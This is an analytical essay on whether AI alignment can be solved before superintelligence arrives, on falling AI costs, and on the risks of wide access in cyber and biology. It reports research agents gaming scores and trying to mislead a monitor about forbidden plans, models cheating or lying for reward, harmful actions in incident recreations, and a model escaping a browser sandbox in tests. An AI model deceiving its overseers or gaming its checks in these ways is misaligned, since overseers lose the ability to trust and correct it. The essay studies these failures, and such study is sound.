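| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
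| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing methods and sharing their results with one another. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a monitoring model checked their code to enforce this. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its score.

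Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. On a single benchmark this is

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

The score for each failure was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would have an arithmetic mean of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%.

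The agents found improvements for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The best methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations, where another AI invented situations to provoke it. This is evidence that some fixes carry over, although the small models had only two to seven billion parameters.

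For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods. All had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

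The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Nobody compared the agents with a human team that had the same number of attempts, or with the strongest researchers at AI companies.

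Some damage may also have gone unnoticed. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Instruction-following scores still fell in all ten cases, by around 10 points or more in half of them. The check could rule out a collapse, but it was too coarse to tell moderate drops like these from chance.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, or 2.4%. Most of these re-ran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and it worked partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

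In the last part of their work, which is the closest to Altman's problem, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours with some 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after the full training. This is a striking result for so little data, but Sonnet was optimising the same kind of audit that supplied the final score. The model it corrected was also only two points ahead on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, 158 to 156. A plan in which each generation aligns the next would need many such steps, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement survives later training on other tasks.

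Chen and colleagues chose problems with good benchmarks because those are comparatively safe to automate. An automated researcher is more dangerous where fallible people have to judge its work, because they can miss its errors. Much of the work still needed to guarantee that a model is aligned has to be judged this way. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to progress more slowly than capability as failures become harder to observe. A failure that appears only after days of work takes days to test for, so agents can't try hundreds of fixes for it in a weekend.

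### The argument that developers get only one try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can solve alignment with anything like present methods before superintelligence arrives. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims into it directly, and many different aims would produce the same good behaviour. The model's actual aims may become visible only in situations unlike its training. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would have uses for the resources people live on, and that people wouldn't be able to stop it.

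Engineers usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares say alignment can't be solved this way, because any system people can safely practise on is by definition too weak to take over, and the first failure of one strong enough to do so would leave no chance to try again. They also reject using AI to do alignment research, because an AI weak enough to trust couldn't solve the problem, one capable of solving it would already be dangerous, and people couldn't reliably tell its good proposals from its bad ones.

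The evolutionary analogy is weaker than it looks because developers can, if imperfectly, aim for a particular motive, examine a system's internals, invent revealing tests and start again with a corrected design, none of which evolution could do. Carlsmith's analysis also allows for a useful range between "too weak" and "too dangerous", because many copies of a system about as good as the best human researchers could do a great deal of checkable work without being superintelligent. How long systems stay in that range depends on how fast capability grows there. A software explosion lasting a few months might pass through it before anyone had finished a serious study.

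The point about having one try still holds despite these replies. Yudkowsky and Soares believe misalignment is nearly certain, but the point doesn't depend on that. Even if the chance were only one in ten, developers couldn't learn from the failure that mattered most.

Christiano has long been more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but he has become much more worried. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarizes lectures he gave in November 2026, in which he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks training now produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and that no available fix is dependable yet. His opinion carries weight because he helped invent both iterated amplification and the training on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible.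 He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, although he was speaking only for himself.

### Correcting mistakes along the way

OpenAI prefers to release AI gradually and fix what goes wrong, rather than wait for a complete solution. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from July of that year. During limited use inside the company, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported gradual deployment.

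Anthropic's figures also suggest that correction helps. In its recreations of the summer's incidents, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for the model involved in the worst incident. Biased reasoning has become less common across its recent models too. But the company never found a single root cause, and the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave outside one.

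Gradual correction works when people notice a failure, survive it and can reverse it. Christiano warns that people may not notice failures, because a model penalised for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Developers would then see fewer failures whether or not the model had improved. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that even if developers solved alignment "in every useful sense", competition would push people to give AI systems more and more authority, because each step would benefit whoever took it. No single step would look like a failure that needed correcting.

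The evidence from 2026 favours a modest version of the gradual approach. Developers can find and reduce many known faults, and AI can now do much of this work cheaply. But developers can't yet predict which faults the next model will have, and a model far stronger than its overseers could do irreversible harm before they noticed. Gradual correction is therefore a reasonable way to improve systems that people can still stop, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that Altman's first step requires.

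Christiano draws the stricter conclusion that developers should pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready, according to TheZvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. This is close to a literal reading of "solve alignment first". Whether alignment came first would then depend on a decision to stop rather than on researchers finishing in time. The limits OpenAI proposed the same month are similar, but Pachocki suggested a better way to monitor models as the condition for raising them. Better monitoring would help developers detect misalignment more reliably, but they would still have to know how to fix it.

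## Would superintelligence become cheap?

The second half of Altman's plan is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available once developers have aligned it. He expects this to be possible because, as automation takes over the building of data centres, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". By his figures, an average ChatGPT query in 2025 used about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a second. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar's worth of electricity would run about 49,000 such queries.

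Altman also thought that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was well within grasp. The phrase goes back to 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that his listeners' children would have electricity too cheap to meter. Uranium was cheap, but reactors were expensive to build, and household electricity is still metered. AI data centres have the same problem today, because power is only a small part of their cost.

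### Chips, buildings, power, staff and profit

A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $526 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building a typical one-gigawatt AI site at $38 billion and the cost of operating it at $0.9 billion a year. If the owner spreads the building cost over the years of use, the total in Epoch AI's model comes to $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of that, and subtraction gives the rest:

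| Part of the cost | Cost a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, mainly AI chips | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Buildings, cooling, networks and other equipment | $2.5 billion | 29% |
| Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.5 billion | 6% |
| Other operating costs | $0.4 billion | 4% |

Electricity is therefore about a sixteenth of the total. The model describes a typical site rather than a real one, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the details. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the building cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If an owner writes off the hardware over five years and everything else over fifteen, the yearly write-off is $6.9 billion, or 13 times the power bill.

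The developer's staff and profit add to these costs. In May 2026 Epoch AI put yearly revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. If an average employee cost $1 million a year, staff would cost 7% of Anthropic's revenue and 15% of OpenAI's. Profit is harder to separate because companies at several stages of supply earn it. The price of a server includes the chip designer's profit, and the designer's costs include the memory maker's profit.

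If everything except electricity became free, the cost of running a data centre would fall about 16-fold, a saving that could happen only once. Whether superintelligence would then be cheap depends on how much electricity it would need, which nobody knows. Suppose a hard research problem took a billion times as much energy as Altman's average query, or 340 megawatt-hours. The electricity would cost about $20,000, and at today's full data-centre costs the bill would be about $330,000. Either sum would be easily affordable for a company but too much for most individuals.

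### What would bring costs down to the price of power

Altman's forecast requires automation well beyond the building site. Robots that pour concrete and lay cables would reduce the costs in the second row of the table, but servers are the largest cost. To make servers cheap, machines would have to run the chip factories, build the equipment inside them and supply the materials.

For superintelligence to become cheap, no essential input could stay scarce, either. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If only a few companies can make a part and demand grows faster than they can expand, its price rises to whatever buyers will pay. Savings made elsewhere then go to those companies instead of to people who use AI. Land, grid connections and electricity could also become scarce, and rapid growth makes this more likely because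 mines and factories take years to open.

Finally, sellers would have to compete hard enough to pass their savings on. Open-weight models add to that competition because any company with chips can offer them, and none can charge much more than the chips cost to run. However, Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a developer that sold its newest model for the price of the electricity would never recover the cost of training it. Competition that made today's AI cheap would therefore remove the usual way of paying for the next model, and governments or other businesses would have to pay for it instead.

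Superintelligence might remove some of these obstacles, for example by designing chips that need less memory. Altman wrote "eventually" and gave no date, so a few decades of expensive chips wouldn't prove him wrong. But his plan depends on superintelligence becoming cheap reasonably soon after it exists, and his argument about electricity doesn't show how soon that would happen.

### Cognitive industrialization

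Genewein and colleagues have a more convincing argument for cheap AI, and it needs no robots. The better hardware and algorithms that multiply effective compute about fourfold a year also cut the cost of a fixed piece of work to about a quarter each year, so that after $n$ years

$$C_n = \frac{C_0}{4^{\,n}}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost today. A workload that now takes $1 billion of computing would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $954 after ten. Only two years of this trend would save as much as the whole of Altman's convergence to the price of power.

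The DeepMind researchers call the result "cognitive industrialization". They compare it to mechanical industrialization, with the mental work that today's AI can do becoming standardised, suppliers becoming interchangeable, and the work becoming a commodity. A computation like the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which reportedly cost millions of dollars, would cost a few dollars in ten years. So would translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language, which AI has already done in under two weeks. None of this requires AI to become more capable. Even if the trend stopped after five years, the $1 billion workload would cost about $1 million.

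Genewein and colleagues list several things that could weaken the effect. More advanced systems may need far more computing power, and much useful work may require those systems. Developers might spend most of their new computing power on research or on simulations that generate training data, leaving less for customers. Tasks that only people can do would become bottlenecks.

The same formula would apply to a superintelligence, but only from the day somebody built one. If its first important job cost $1 billion, an equivalent job would still cost about $1 million five years later. Five years could be a long time if each new generation of systems arrived within months.

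### Why estimates of falling prices disagree

Past prices should show whether a fourfold yearly fall is realistic, but the published estimates are far apart.

The largest declines are in prices per token. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching earlier models' scores fell on six benchmarks. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, including 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 18 cents per million tokens and did slightly better on a general-knowledge test. The steepest declines came in the year before Epoch AI published these figures, so it is less clear that they will continue.

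Price per token can be misleading because newer models often use many more tokens. A reasoning model, for example, may write thousands of tokens before giving a one-line answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price. By this measure, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

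Their figures also allow a rough split between the causes, which multiply together:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | From algorithms | From hardware | From competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

To estimate how much of the fall in prices was due to competition, Gundlach and colleagues compared all models with open-weight ones, whose sellers already have thin margins. The method is crude, but separating out competition matters for forecasting because sellers can give up their profit only once. With the effect of competition removed, prices fell a little under fivefold a year on both benchmarks, close to DeepMind's figure. The agreement isn't independent support, because DeepMind's estimate of algorithmic progress relied on this study.

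The estimates are also imprecise. For open-weight models on the science questions, the 90% confidence interval for the fall in cost runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold a year. Over ten years, a cost of $1 billion would fall to about $385,000 at the low end of that range and to 14 cents at the high end. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, the data are so sparse that they are consistent with no fall.

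Two other measures of whole tasks also show costs falling steeply. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the Aider coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025. Running a benchmark is much simpler than deploying and maintaining a product. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI's price was falling 13-fold a year, faster than that of any other transformative technology.

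All these studies look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asked how prices had moved across the whole market. He estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and fitted the equation

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\,\theta + \delta_t$$

where $p$ is a model's listed price per token, $\theta$ is its capability and $\beta$ is the extra price that capability commands. The term $\delta_t$ is the price level in month $t$ for a model of constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell by only about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average listed price actually rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more for similar money. Half of it happened in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July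 2026 there was no fall at all.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) grouped models by market tier and found that prices fell at similar rates. They halved every 1.1 years for economy models (a 47% fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (36% per year).

Once Zhu adjusts for quality, his data don't establish any decline in the price of a completed task. This result is weak because his only measurement of how many tokens each model uses dates from July or August 2026, and he had to apply it to every earlier month. The data also include just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study. Zhu concludes that the data can't test Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate.

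Much of the disagreement comes from whether buyers switch models. Buyers who move to the cheapest adequate model every few months get roughly the steep declines, while those who keep the same model pay only about 7% less each year. Buyers do seem to switch. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell sevenfold a year, and 21-fold when he gave more weight to the most-used models. But switching can't explain all of the disagreement. Even the prices of the cheapest capable models in his main data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability required, so the decline may also have slowed since 2024.

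The choice of estimate makes a large difference over a decade. If prices fell 40% a year, DeepMind's $1 billion workload would still cost $47 million after six years and $6 million after ten. If they fell 13-fold a year, it would cost $207 after six years and less than a cent after ten. The last figure is unreliable, because a rate that held for three years may not hold for ten. A fourfold fall each year is a reasonable middle estimate for someone who always uses the cheapest suitable model, but the most recent prices suggest that the fall could be slower.

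### Yesterday's best and today's best

While the cost of a fixed score was falling, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on the same benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both can happen at once. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much. If these trends continue, a job that costs $1 on today's best model would cost 10 to 20 cents in a year for the same quality of result, but $3 to $18 on next year's best model.

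The frontier estimate seems to rest on only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark, so its exact size is not very reliable. Some of the progress clearly came from spending more. On the science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved at only about half the overall rate, though on mathematics and software the difference was small.

Older abilities can become cheap within months. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the budget models of 2026 match the flagships of three months earlier on most agentic and professional benchmarks. That delay hardly matters to someone who wants help with a tax return, and a cheap superintelligence from last year would help them as well as a new one.

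There are good reasons to doubt that the best systems will become unaffordable. A Redwood Research analysis argues that frontier models have become more expensive to run because they now complete longer tasks, which people would also charge more to do. On tasks that the models complete half the time, they cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share hasn't increased. Allowing for an average of two attempts per success doubles it to 6%, which is still very cheap, although someone also has to notice which attempts failed. But this comparison doesn't cover the tasks that distinguish a superintelligence, which are those no person can do, and its owner could charge whatever the results were worth.

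It is also unclear how long a new ability stays expensive. Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models mostly by teaching them to think for longer, which customers pay for each time they use the model. In its reply, Epoch AI accepts much of this, since harder tasks often need more steps and training alone can't reduce them to a short answer. But it adds that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

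The gap between old and new models matters most where people compete. Suppose a defender and an attacker are both searching a program for the same flaw, and each one's chance of finding it first equals their share of the searching. If the defender makes $d$ searches and the attacker makes $a$, the defender's chance is

$$P = \frac{d}{d+a}$$

If searches become 100 times cheaper and both sides spend as much as before, $d$ and $a$ both grow 100-fold and $P$ stays the same, so the defender is no safer. If the attacker also has a better model that finds flaws the defender's model misses, the defender has to buy that model too. Genewein and colleagues give cyber-defence as their example of work for which frontier models may remain necessary, because lower prices encourage both sides to use far more AI.

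Countries face the same difficulty. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that this model lags behind whatever its adversaries may have. Keeping up would require training runs that could cost one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027, as well as the leading companies' know-how, which money alone doesn't buy. A year-old superintelligence that was almost free would be extremely useful in medicine, but it might not protect a country well against a newer one.

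### More use as prices fall

Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower spending. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. If the quantity of AI work that people buy is proportional to $p^{-\varepsilon}$, where $p$ is its price, then total spending is

$$\text{spending} \propto p^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

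The exponent $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly buyers respond to price. When it is above 1, spending rises as the price falls. With $\varepsilon = 2$, for example, if the price falls to a quarter, people buy 16 times as much and spend four times as much.

Spending on AI is rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI puts the growth at fourfold a year. We can't infer $\varepsilon$ from this growth, because customers also came for things that older models couldn't do. People have also spent part of the savings on better answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a typical new model on their benchmarks stayed flat or rose, as models became larger and reasoned for longer. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to test on SWE-bench Verified, which is a problem for university researchers.

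High demand can keep the price up when supply is limited. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped in AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If the world's 8.2 billion people shared them equally, each person would get between 6 and 30 minutes of agent time a day. Companies that could earn money with the agents would bid for that time. The price would then depend on what the work was worth to them, and could stay far above the cost of electricity. With efficient open models, the same memory could run billions of less capable agents, enough for many people to have one working all day.

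## Is it safe to give everyone access?

If superintelligence became cheap enough for nearly everyone to use, people who wanted to do harm could use it too. Altman accepts this risk because he expects society to learn and adapt quickly. Solving alignment would remove only part of the risk, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants will also help a malicious user. An AI aligned with what people collectively want, which is Altman's standard, would refuse to help that user. Everyone's safety would then depend on whether its refusals held up against people trying to get around them.

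### The case for wide access

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, argues for gradual release because the company now believes AGI will not arrive in one sudden jump. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can learn how to make the next one safe by watching how people use the current one. While a system is still too weak to cause a disaster, users discover abuses that no tester thought of. Schools, banks and governments also get time to adjust. Holding models back would postpone these lessons until the models were much stronger.

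OpenAI's writing also implies, but doesn't quite state, an argument that defenders outnumber attackers. Most people don't want to hurt anyone, so wide access should strengthen far more defenders than attackers. Altman and Pachocki come closest to saying this when they write that spreading power lets more of the world help build a "resilience ecosystem". By resilience they mean the organisations, systems and people that help society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption by AI. They compare it with the seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests that made cars safe enough for mass use.

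In his Delhi speech of February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), Altman presented wide access as a trade-off. In his view, sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong so that no single thing goes "mega wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian control. He called resilience a core safety strategy, though not the only one. His example was pathogens made with the help of open-source biology models, which no single developer can prevent by being careful.

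Cars also show how slowly resilience can develop. American law didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford launched the Model T. Driving licences also restrict access. Most importantly, even a terrible crash kills only the people nearby, so society could survive millions of crashes while learning from them.

Altman told the Delhi audience that gradual release had been "working surprisingly well so far". This is true of the harms that earlier models could cause, but those models were too weak to test gradual release against the worst harms. Learning from small mistakes also requires the mistakes to be visible. When someone uses AI to commit fraud, the victims complain and banks can respond. But someone who tries to make a pathogen and fails may leave no trace, so the first attempt anyone hears about could be a successful one.

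Miles Brundage disputed the 2025 post's account of GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the post tilted the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is hard to get for a harm that hasn't happened yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that uncertainty should lead to the opposite policy, and that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that. This argument applies to building superintelligence as well as to releasing it. It is much weaker for today's models, because the possible losses are smaller and developers do learn something from releasing them.

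### When one user is enough

For most crimes, the balance between defenders and attackers matters. For a catastrophe that a single person could cause, the number of well-meaning users is almost irrelevant. Suppose an AI has $N$ users, a share $m$ of them would attempt a catastrophe, and each attempt succeeds with probability $q$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

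$$P = 1-(1-q)^{mN}$$

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the formula behaves when one person in a million would try:

| Users | People who would try | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 billion, with better safeguards | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

The other 999,999 people in every million help only if their work lowers $q$, for example by fixing software or making vaccines. Restricting access lowers $N$, and checking who the users are lowers $m$. The attempts aren't independent, because one person who finds a way around the safeguards can publish it.

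Nate Soares of MIRI raised the problem of access before GPT-4 came out, after Altman showed him a draft of OpenAI's 2023 plan. One sentence in the draft called for people to share widely and fairly in the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance, and OpenAI later published that sentence unchanged. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares fully supported sharing the benefits. But he compared equal access to early AGI with "a nuclear bomb in every household", because he expected the first such systems to be powerful enough to overwhelm the rest of the world. He also thought that governing AGI by committee in an emergency was a bad idea.

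Soares thought it critical that everyone should have similar access once the period of acute danger had passed, so his disagreement with Altman is partly about timing. He also considered accidents a much bigger danger than misuse, so criminals weren't his main reason for restricting access. People could still benefit from a superintelligence without being able to use it, for example by taking a medicine it designed. In a 2025 post, OpenAI said it might release tools or technologies that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

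However, someone would still have to run the AI and decide which benefits to share. Altman argued in Delhi that every AI company's vision comes down to either unilateral control or decentralised power. This is a serious objection to restricting access permanently, but it is less persuasive against temporarily restricting a few dangerous abilities, because a company can withhold help with hacking while letting everyone use the same model for medicine, law or business.

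### Attack and defence in software

Computer security offers the best evidence on whether defenders would win. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both sides, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges. Defenders have some advantages, since they can often read source code that attackers can't see, they can get a new model first, and a good repair removes a flaw permanently. But an attacker needs only one open flaw, so defenders can win only if they repair nearly all of them. If a program has 100 flaws, its defenders repair 95, and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the rest, the attacker has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If the defenders repair 99, that chance drops to 20%.

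In 2026, AI made large searches for software flaws affordable. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. A separate search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, covered 948 issues and cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per issue. Press accounts disagree on whether the model built working attacks for all 948 or prepared repairs for 948 potential problems. These are OpenAI's own claims, but people with less reason to exaggerate have also found AI useful. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that in a review by two EU cybersecurity bodies, which used several companies' models, software maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% as genuine.

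AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Someone has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and get it onto every affected machine. OpenAI now sells agents that propose repairs and test whether they block the attack, but engineers still review each one before using it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Poland's national cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released repairs, and the team confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already seen, but every router owner still had to install them. A repair can also help attackers at first, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

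Altman expects the problem to get worse before it gets better. In the interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he predicted many more serious vulnerabilities than even well-informed people expect. The interview followed the discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Some had apparently gone unnoticed for two decades, mainly because nobody had thoroughly searched for them. He thinks people will have to redesign routers, operating systems and applications rather than keep repairing them, and that AI will make this affordable. The redesign would be a lasting improvement, but it will take years, and attackers can use the same AI in the meantime.

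Government tests suggest that attackers' tools are improving quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. One model had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. In 2026, models did better than expected from the institute's earlier trend. Test targets usually lack the staff who would notice an intruder in a real company, so these results are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often its attacks would succeed.

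### What the biology trial found

Defence is probably harder in biology, because nobody can send a repair to eight billion human bodies. The best direct evidence on misuse is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. Half could use the internet and AI models, and the other half only the internet.

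AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish.

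The trial is good evidence that an AI model from mid-2025 couldn't turn most beginners into competent virologists within weeks. Much of the difficulty was manual, and written advice is of limited help with that. But by a standard calculation, a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect on the main result only if AI raised completion from about 7% to over 20%. A much smaller increase would matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

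The trial also can't settle the question for the models of late 2026, which are much more capable than those the participants used. It didn't test people with some biological training, who may be the more worrying users because they already have the manual skills and lack only the knowledge. A superintelligence could also reduce the need for manual skill by watching the user through a camera and correcting each mistake, or by directing an automated laboratory. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with each generation of models, and every trial takes months.

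### How developers restricted their strongest models in 2026

OpenAI made an exception in its 2023 plan, writing that if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were empowering malicious actors, it would significantly change its approach to releasing models. Something like this happened in cybersecurity in 2026.

Anthropic acted first, announcing Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, in April without releasing it to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that only a consortium of technology companies could use it, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The initiative was meant to give defenders a head start. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), companies critical to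 the internet and the maintainers of open-source software had priority, because hundreds of millions of people depend on their code. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.

OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath.

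OpenAI still released Astra widely, with its most advanced cyber abilities blocked for ordinary users. A small group of testers got those abilities first, and approved defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A separate tier, Daybreak Red, covers offensive testing, in which security teams attack systems with the owner's permission. The two companies' arrangements look similar:

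| Who can use it | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Claude Fable 5.1, which declines high-risk cyber and biology requests or passes them to other models | GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced cyber work |
| Vetted organisations | Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards | Astra's advanced cyber abilities, through Daybreak Blue |
| Smaller groups | Mythos Preview, for Glasswing partners | GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers |

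mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Tiered access therefore changes the meaning of "widely available". Anyone can use a very strong model for nearly everything, while a few of its abilities require approval. This is much closer to Altman's vision than keeping the whole model secret, and it would also give Soares part of what he wanted.

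Altman wanted society to set the limits, but in these cases the companies mostly decided, along with the US government. Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 for a time, and restored it to some American organisations only after the government approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A hospital or a small software project may need the best defensive tools as much as a large technology company, but find it harder to get on the list. OpenAI has offered defenders $1 billion in credits, which helps with the cost, but they still need approval.

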